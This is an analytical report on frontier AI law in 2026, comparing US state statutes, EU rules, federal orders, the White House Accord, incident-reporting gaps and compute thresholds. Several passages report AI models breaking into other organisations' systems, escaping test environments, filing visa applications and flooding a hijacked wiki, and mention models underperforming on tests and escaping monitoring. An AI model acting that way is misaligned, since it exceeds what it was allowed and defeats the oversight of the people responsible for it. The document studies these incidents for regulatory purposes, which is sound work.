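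The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the company releases it to trusted partners. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Officials could start testing it on 1 September, and the banks could spend October using it to find and fix flaws in their systems. This head start is useful, but the company has to agree to it. Officials cannot use the order to require a licence or approval before release.

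The Congressional Research Service identifies several possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The US state laws and the EU's Code cover both dangers. But a test of ability can identify a dangerous model that was trained with too little computation to meet a compute threshold. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the NSA decides which models qualify, since the benchmarking process is classified.

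On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government issued a mandatory export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, according to CSIS. Export controls usually cover goods and technology that leave the country, but they can also apply inside it because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

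The directive shows that the federal government can restrict a model quickly without waiting for Congress. But nationality is a crude measure of risk, because such a rule shuts out a British hospital's security team while leaving an American criminal with access. It also does nothing about loss of control, since a model can escape during a test whether or not it has foreign users.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

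By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had reported that models got out of their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

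The text takes up a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
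3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The original Accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after meeting with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

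These steps can be checked, and the first deadline is close. But a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The published Accord commitments also don't specify how independent the auditor must be or what it may see, while the Illinois law specifies both.

The board committee may matter most, because directors who receive safety warnings themselves can overrule executives who disregard them, if they are willing to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded safety warnings from inside the company months before its models first broke into other organisations' computers. Another internal team would not have helped if executives had ignored it too.

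Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. For now, the most plausible legal threat is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawsuit under consumer protection law, which prohibits companies from deceiving customers about their practices. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit might face such a case, but one that missed a deadline probably would not.

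The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately, and warned that delay "will not be tolerated".

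They did not say what would happen to a company that delayed. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and began planning a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

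### How federal law displaces state law

The administration has been more willing to limit states' AI rules than to write its own. Its power to limit them depends on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. A court would decide the question in steps.

A court would first ask whether the federal measure is law. Acts of Congress are law, and so are regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. An executive order mainly directs federal officials. It can bind others only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, and no statute lets a president cancel state AI laws. The Supreme Court applied a similar principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that a presidential memorandum could not force Texas to follow an international court's judgment. The Accord has even less legal force, because companies signed it voluntarily.

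If Congress has passed a statute, the court asks whether Congress had the power to pass it. That step would be easy here, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and developers sell their models across the country.

Congress can displace state law by listing the laws it wants to override or by regulating a subject so fully that it leaves no room for state rules. Even if it does neither, a state rule gives way when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state rule obstructs the federal one. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and said nothing about state law. California's 15-day deadline would probably survive, because a company could comply with both laws by reporting to both governments within 72 hours. If Congress also barred states from enforcing their own reporting rules for frontier models, California could no longer enforce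 its deadline.

### Congress has not agreed on pre-emption

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the broadest version, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. Senate supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then tried to shorten it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Republican leaders tried again to pass similar language in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

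A moratorium with no federal rules to replace the state ones also carries a legal risk. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can regulate private companies but cannot order state legislatures not to legislate. Defenders would answer that a moratorium gives companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, much as the law deregulating airlines did. That reply is fairly strong, but a law with federal standards would avoid most of the problem.

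In March 2026, the White House recommended legislation in seven areas. It wanted a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a narrower draft. It would pre-empt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Because the draft covers only development, it may spare many state laws on how people use AI, for example in hiring, but frontier laws are largely about development. If the pre-emption began in 2027, it could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers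 of advanced AI.

In July, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that also covers security testing. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

A bargain is easy to imagine because companies want one set of rules, safety advocates want rules that apply nationwide, and CSIS argues that existing state laws provide a blueprint. The hard part is agreeing on how strict the federal rules must be before they replace state laws.

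### The December 2025 order

After Congress failed to act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 aimed at weakening state AI laws. It required the Justice Department to set up an AI litigation task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could threaten laws like California's SB 53.

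The order does not cancel any state law. The federal government still has to win each case in court, and it has few statutes to rely on because Congress has not regulated frontier models. The voluntary order of June 2026 adds little to the federal case, since a developer can give the NSA early access and still file its reports in California.

The funding threat also has limits. Congress decides what conditions come with federal money, and an agency can add one only if the relevant statute allows it. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), conditions must also be clear and related to the purpose of the programme. Rural broadband has no obvious link to safety frameworks for frontier models. Even so, a poorer state might drop a bill rather than risk losing the money during a legal dispute.

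The FCC route also looks weak, because the commission has authority over communications by wire and radio and would have to persuade a court that this includes training AI models.

### The constitutional arguments

The federal government's most obvious argument is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. Courts have long held that the Constitution limits such burdens even where Congress has not legislated. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule can in practice apply to a developer in Texas and its customers in Ohio. If all fifty states passed such rules, they could conflict.

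In response, California can cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other places raised nearly all of the animals. The Court refused to strike down the ban merely because it changed how companies behaved in other states. All three frontier laws treat local and outside developers alike.

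But the justices in *Ross* disagreed about when judges may weigh a law's costs against its benefits. If a court did weigh them, a state defending a frontier AI law would have to put a value on preventing catastrophes that may never happen. The state's best evidence would be that compliance costs little for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

The free speech argument is a greater threat to the state laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and all three frontier laws require developers to publish documents about risk. Courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, such as a list of ingredients. A model's release date easily fits that description, but a company's opinion on how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe fits less well.

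The companies can cite as precedent a 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. xAI also made a free speech argument when it sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The states reply that safety frameworks concern a product's hazards, not a company's views on political controversies. Developers also choose their own thresholds, so the state does not dictate the content. This seems the better argument, although a judge might treat facts about testing differently from predictions about risk. Even if the states lost, parts of the laws could survive, because whistleblower protection and the Illinois audit mostly regulate what companies do rather than what they say.

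No court appears to have ruled on the frontier provisions of any of the three laws, and two of the laws have not yet taken effect. Developers may also be reluctant to sue. CSIS notes that Anthropic designed its own transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety framework would have to explain why being legally required to publish one harms it.

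### What US states can do abroad

US states have much less freedom to deal with foreign governments. The Constitution forbids them to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for other agreements with foreign powers, although courts have generally applied the consent requirement only to agreements that increase a state's power at the federal government's expense. California could not join a treaty on frontier AI, even though its laws apply to more of the leading developers than most national laws do.

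Courts can also strike down an ordinary state law that interferes with foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because Congress had already given the president control over sanctions. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the frontier AI laws because it concerned disclosure. California had required insurers to publish information about policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Court held, five to four, that this requirement conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments.

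The administration could cite *Garamendi* to argue that state AI rules undermine its policy of winning a race with China. But the Court relied on formal agreements with other countries, and an AI strategy is not such an agreement. A safety law that applies to every developer, whatever its nationality, should be fairly safe from this challenge. A state would run a much greater risk if it banned Chinese models in response to Beijing's conduct, or required developers to give foreign officials access to models that federal export controls cover.

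States can still sign non-binding memoranda, and California has signed many on climate change. It has even linked its carbon market to Quebec's. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the link amounted to a treaty or an unlawful agreement, and a federal court in California ruled for the state in 2020. Under the arrangement, California and Quebec had each kept their own law and could leave.

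No US state appears to have signed a memorandum with a foreign government specifically about the safety of frontier AI models, but states have aligned their rules in other ways. California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks, and the state laws already share their core requirements with the EU's Code of Practice.

A memorandum could go further without creating legal duties. For example, California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office could agree on a common form for incident reports. Exchanging the confidential reports would be harder because each office would need permission under its own law, and federal officials might object if a report described flaws in American infrastructure.

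## Would the same model and the same incident be treated alike everywhere?

The same model or incident would often be treated differently in different places. A developer can have a full set of safety duties for a model in the EU and none for it in California, and the EU can require a report of a stolen model when no US state does. These differences are easy to miss because the laws require much the same things of developers.

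### Similar duties for different models

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six came from US states: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which were already law, Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed that July, the pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's vetoed SB 1047. The others were the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. All nine ask a developer to do four things:

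- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- assess the risks of its models;
- take measures to reduce those risks;
- publish the framework, at least in part.

The rules on publishing a developer's framework are only loosely alike. California requires a large developer to publish its whole framework, except for redactions that it must justify. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office gets the full document, but the public may get only a summary.

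The frameworks differ much more in scope, and CSIS identifies four differences. First, they place duties on different parties. SB 1047 would have placed them on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, while California's current law applies only to developers. Second, the EU's threshold covers roughly six times as many models as California's, because CSIS found about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in addition to the three above 10^26. Third, the EU covers more risks, such as large-scale manipulation. Fourth, the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or very large losses, while one death can be a serious incident in the EU.

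The table adds South Korea, which CSIS did not study. For Illinois, it gives the 72-hour deadline in the enacted law instead of the 15 days CSIS lists.

| | Threshold | Risks covered | Outside evaluation | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, others the developer finds | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
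| California | Above 10^26; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | CBRN, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Developers disclose their use of it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
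| Illinois | As in California | As in California | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | 72 hours under the enacted law; 24 hours if lives are in danger | As in New York |
| South Korea | At least 10^26, plus two other conditions | Broad, serious effects on life, safety or basic rights | Not required | No fixed deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. California would have to prove 300 separate violations to reach the same amount.

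### A mid-sized company with a large model

Suppose a company with $300 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it worldwide.

In the EU, the model is at three times the threshold, so the law presumes that it has systemic risk, whatever the company's revenue. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It also has the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data. If it follows the Code, it needs a safety framework, a Model Report and usually outside evaluators. Three per cent of its revenue is only $9 million, so the €15 million maximum applies. A fine could cost the company more than 5% of a year's revenue, a larger share than the biggest developers risk.

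The company has no duties under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because its model used less than a third of the compute that would make it a frontier model. Unless the company has trained a bigger model, or begun to, it does not even have to publish this model's release date. South Korea's frontier rule does not apply either, but the company must tell Korean users that they are dealing with generative AI. China's rules for public chatbots apply regardless of compute, so the company would need a security assessment and registration there. Japan and the United Kingdom have no binding frontier rules.

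The answer in the US states would change if the company kept training the model. Their laws count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 8 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the company a frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report safety incidents, but with $300 million in revenue, it would need no safety framework and risk no civil penalty. If a corporation with $1 billion in revenue then bought it, the two companies' revenues would be counted together and the full duties would apply, even though the model had not changed.

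### A stolen model and a hospital

Suppose a developer large enough to fall under all these laws trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it in Europe and the United States. On 1 March 2027 it discovers that someone has copied the model's weights. On 10 March, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital network, and a patient is injured when equipment fails. The developer learns of the attack, the injury and its model's role on 12 March.

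Under the EU's Code, the theft of the weights is reportable in itself, and the developer should send the AI Office a first report by 6 March. The AI Act also requires the developer to tell national authorities "as appropriate", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. For the attack, the developer has until 27 March to report serious harm to the patient's health, until 22 March if the patient dies, and until 14 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The disruption might not qualify if the hospital restores its systems from backups over a weekend. A developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadlines, but the Act still requires it to report "without undue delay".

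On 6 March, the developer does not have to report the theft to any US state, because the three state laws count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Once the developer learns of the patient's injury, the 72-hour limit in the enacted New York and Illinois laws gives it until 15 March to tell New York's new AI office and, in Illinois, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It has until 27 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. Lawyers could also argue over whether the theft "resulted in" an injury from a machine failure nine days later.

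If more lives are in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police. But this deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft of a model isn't one until somebody is hurt. Read literally, the state laws would let a developer stay silent while criminals used its stolen model to attack a hospital, as long as the developer knew of no injuries.

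Suppose instead that every patient is safe but the hospital loses $200 million. In the EU, the developer would still have to report the theft, and perhaps the damage. It would not have to report anything to the US states, because the loss is too small to be a catastrophe under their laws and the criminals were directing the model. South Korea requires developers above its threshold to monitor and respond to incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting them. In the United Kingdom, the developer would have no duty until the pending cybersecurity bill becomes law, and perhaps not even then. The hospital would have separate duties under cybersecurity and privacy laws.

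The model's size matters here too. If the thieves had taken the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model from the $300 million company, the EU's deadlines would be the same, but the state laws would not require a report even if patients died. In AGORA's copy, California's law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

### What happened with real incidents

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 produced a similar split. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the EU's law required a report. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The paper warns, however, that the law may not require a report for future incidents.

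It is doubtful that the US state laws required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, which leaves only deception by the model. That category also requires the incident to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and they doubt that the breach did, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. They also object that a company may need a long investigation to establish whether its model was deceptive, although a report is meant to start that investigation.

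This criticism is persuasive, and people on both sides of the original fight over SB 53 now accept that the law is too narrow. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

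The EU's rules also have a gap. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts in two months on the wiki they used as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway. A strict deadline alone would not have helped, because outside researchers had discovered the posts.

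### Do compute thresholds still find the frontier?

The answers in both worked examples depend on training compute, which has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures.

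backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figures Anthropic disclosed include reinforcement learning and other later training. The state laws also count this training, so the models are below California's threshold.

A 10^26 threshold therefore misses most of a leading developer's recent models, but it may still cover the developer. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26. If even one Claude model did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and has the full duties under the state laws.

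But those duties mostly concern frontier models. Suppose a large developer releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in spring and a more capable one trained with 6 × 10^25 in autumn. California's law requires the developer to cover the spring model in its framework, publish a risk summary for it and report its incidents. None of this applies to the autumn model, although it is more dangerous. A developer that never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the law, however capable its models become.

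A 10^25 rule would cover both models. It would probably also cover many of the Claude models that California's rule misses, but Kaplan did not publish exact figures, and he wrote that many had used "considerably less" than 10^26. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The company expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

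Lowering the threshold buys time, but perhaps not very much. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take:

- 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 after one year;
- 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

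It would fall below 10^25 after about 15 months. The newest models might stay above that threshold longer, because developers also keep adding compute. But a law meant to cover, for example, any model able to hack a hospital would need a new threshold almost every year.

Training compute figures are also hard to check because developers keep them secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates were wrong about Anthropic. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. He may be right, but OpenAI's figures are not public, and he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know its competitors' data. Arnold and Llerena's explanation, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, holds regardless of the models' size.

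### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

**Capability tests** more directly measure what legislators care about. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports data from Kaplan in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149. CSIS lists GPT-4.5, but not o3, among the three models above 10^26. If the estimates are right, a 10^26 rule would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one. The two scores come from different test settings, so the exact gap is uncertain.

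The measure a law uses matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's data suggest loss can miss large improvements too. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may create its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems.

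A legislature could also set a level on a scale like Ho and colleagues', which combines many benchmarks into one score. But a model with a modest overall score might still be excellent at designing pathogens. Test results also arrive after much of the training is over, and a model may perform below its ability on the tests. The best argument for using compute is still that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

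**Revenue thresholds** are the easiest to check, because companies already report their revenue to tax authorities and often to investors. They exempt small businesses but don't measure danger, as the $300 million company shows.

Michigan's bill uses spending, which is a closer measure of what a developer is building. Performing 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 17 million H100 chip-hours at 490 trillion operations a second, the speed implied by the European Commission's example. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs $34 million. The $300 million company's model would easily exceed Michigan's $5 million threshold for a single model, so the bill would apply if the company had also spent over $100 million on all its models in the past year.

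Rules based on spending could also cover efficient models like DeepSeek's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's threshold missed these models, although American government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But companies can dispute which costs count. The $6 million reported for DeepSeek-R1 seems to leave out the cost of most of the experiments that led to it. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed dollar limit gradually covers more models.

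**Designation by a regulator** handles exceptions best. The European Commission can impose the full set of duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP if it is capable enough. An earlier version of SB 53 contained a weaker form of this power. It would have let California's Attorney General alert legislators to dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would have required a new law. CSIS thinks other US legislators should consider direct designation. But the regulator needs evidence and staff, and may designate a model too late if its developer has kept it secret.

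Combining a compute threshold, testing and designation would avoid most of these weaknesses. A government could require developers of models above a fairly low compute threshold to notify it before training and run basic tests, then use the results to decide which models get the expensive duties. It could designate any models the threshold missed. The EU has the low threshold and the power to designate, but a developer that thinks its model is harmless has to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

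California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can change it. If California alone moved its threshold to 10^25, its rules would be closer to the EU's, but developers would face two thresholds across the three US states that now share one.

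## Does a rule in one place change behaviour elsewhere?

Rules on frontier AI have so far spread most clearly between US states. The best evidence that they spread across the Atlantic comes from documents that companies write to satisfy several regulators at once, and these rarely show whether a law changed what a company does.

A rule in one place can change behaviour elsewhere in five ways. A company may apply the strictest rule to everything it sells. Lawmakers may copy another legislature's text, or turn companies' voluntary promises into law. Regulators in different places may rely on the same technical standards, and one authority may accept compliance with another's rules.

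### One model for every market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad. A company that must meet those rules in Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to make two versions. The similar "California effect" is named after the state's strict car emission standards.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the draft AI Act, three years before its duties for models took effect. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad without having to, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt rules that the EU influenced. Five conditions make the de facto effect more likely:

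1. The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry.
2. EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules on at least some points.
3. The EU has the expertise to write good rules and the capacity to punish violations.
4. Companies and customers do not abandon the product when the rules raise its cost or lower its quality.
5. Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

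Frontier AI easily meets the first two conditions. The EU has 450 million consumers, very few companies build frontier models, and EU rules cover more models and more risks than those of any US state. The third is doubtful because the AI Office has so few staff. The fourth has mostly held, since the large American developers still sell in Europe, though some releases came late there.

Whether the fifth condition is met depends on the duty. Nobody would train a second frontier model just for Europe, because the computing alone costs tens of millions of dollars. A developer that tests its model for loss of control before selling it in Paris has therefore also tested the model it sells in Chicago. But it can easily send a report only to the AI Office. Filters on a chatbot's answers are an intermediate case, since a company can switch them on country by country. Testing is therefore likely to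 spread further than reporting.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, fits this pattern fairly well. It serves as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary that the EU's Code calls for. It covers harmful manipulation, which is a compulsory risk under the Code but is left out of California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also covers models that exceed only the EU's lower compute threshold. California's law had some influence too, because OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

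The reporting duties have spread less widely. OpenAI promises to update a model's report when its safety case weakens, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Even in the section on manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no capability tiers and does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. OpenAI (2026) also describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond the law, so it might have done much of the testing anyway.

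Broader figures look more impressive than they are. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of those citing the Act had headquarters outside the EU. But only 13% of all the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

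That is about 3% of the sample. Many of the 96 probably sell in the EU and have to comply there anyway, and a company can cite a law without changing its product. The Foundation itself calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

### How the 2022 forecast has held up

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about a de facto effect for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Nobody can properly test that prediction yet because the EU has delayed the rules for these systems. They were more tentative about what they called foundation models, which the draft Act barely covered. OpenAI's document supports a modest version of their forecast for these models.

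They also thought the EU was unlikely to influence US federal law but might influence California, which had already adopted privacy rules similar to the EU's. The prediction about federal law has held so far. California's SB 53 shares its core duties with the EU's Code, though the similarity may have other causes. They also expected China to borrow more from the EU than the United States would, but there is little evidence of this on frontier AI, where China still relies on voluntary guidance.

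Some governments may wait to see whether a rule works before they copy it. The European think tank interface argues that the EU's Code could give other governments evidence of what frontier companies actually do, if the AI Office manages to implement it.

### Copied laws and copied promises

 

New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case of copying. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the act's final text follows California's law even in its schedule for confidential risk summaries. After Illinois also followed California, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the template had "effectively become a national standard".

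New York weakened its law by copying California's template. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the bill that New York's legislature first passed would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. California's template has no such ban. Illinois then strengthened the template by adding audits. The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law requires officials to study a similar system (DLA Piper, 2026). Both appeared at around the same time as the Illinois law, so they may not be copies of it.

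Lawmakers have also copied companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned their voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. The EU's drafters had similar material to draw on, some of it from the promises companies made in Seoul. For most of the safety measures in a late draft of the Code, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. A law that copies the leading companies' practices changes little for them, although it makes those practices harder to abandon.

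### Shared standards and recognised rules

Technical standards can spread a practice between countries without anyone copying a law. OpenAI says its framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and on the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency.

Standards for testing frontier models are much less mature. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) proposes a common template for every evaluation summary. Each summary would list the model version, the access evaluators had, the methods they used to bring out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether a test done for the AI Office met Japan's requirements without repeating it, even if Japan and the EU disagreed on how much risk is acceptable. Christoph concedes that countries that hope to build AI may still prefer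 their own systems, even at a higher cost.

SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own incident-reporting rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to require any report to California.

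California could enforce a federal standard even if it is voluntary at the federal level. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance that asks developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and California designates it. A developer that declares it will follow the guidance can report to the agency alone. If it then misses the 72-hour deadline, it violates California law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

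New York and Illinois also allow for recognition of federal standards. New York, like California, limits this to incident reporting, while Illinois requires a federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and audits too, according to Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois agency must designate an equivalent standard if one exists, while California's office may choose whether to do so. By early December 2026 there was no general federal reporting rule for frontier incidents, so the three states had little to recognise.

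None of these provisions covers foreign rules. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI had asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company argued that national bodies can use secret information to run tests that a state cannot match. The point about testing is fair, but signing the Code does not prove that a company follows it, and a federal testing agreement does not require a company to publish a safety framework. Under the proposal, a developer could have chosen whichever option was less demanding.

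### A Brussels effect, or the same people?

CSIS argues that the laws evolved together between the autumn of 2023 and 2025 because the same people worked on them, and doubts that their similarities come mainly from the EU exporting its model. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began leading a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the California report behind SB 53. Many of the same campaign groups, some funded by the same philanthropists, took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same few companies lobbied on both sides.

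The compute thresholds are good evidence for this explanation. The three US states and South Korea use 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's executive order, rather than the EU's 10^25. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter rules than the EU. The American threshold spread even though it was not stricter, and it remained in use after the order was revoked.

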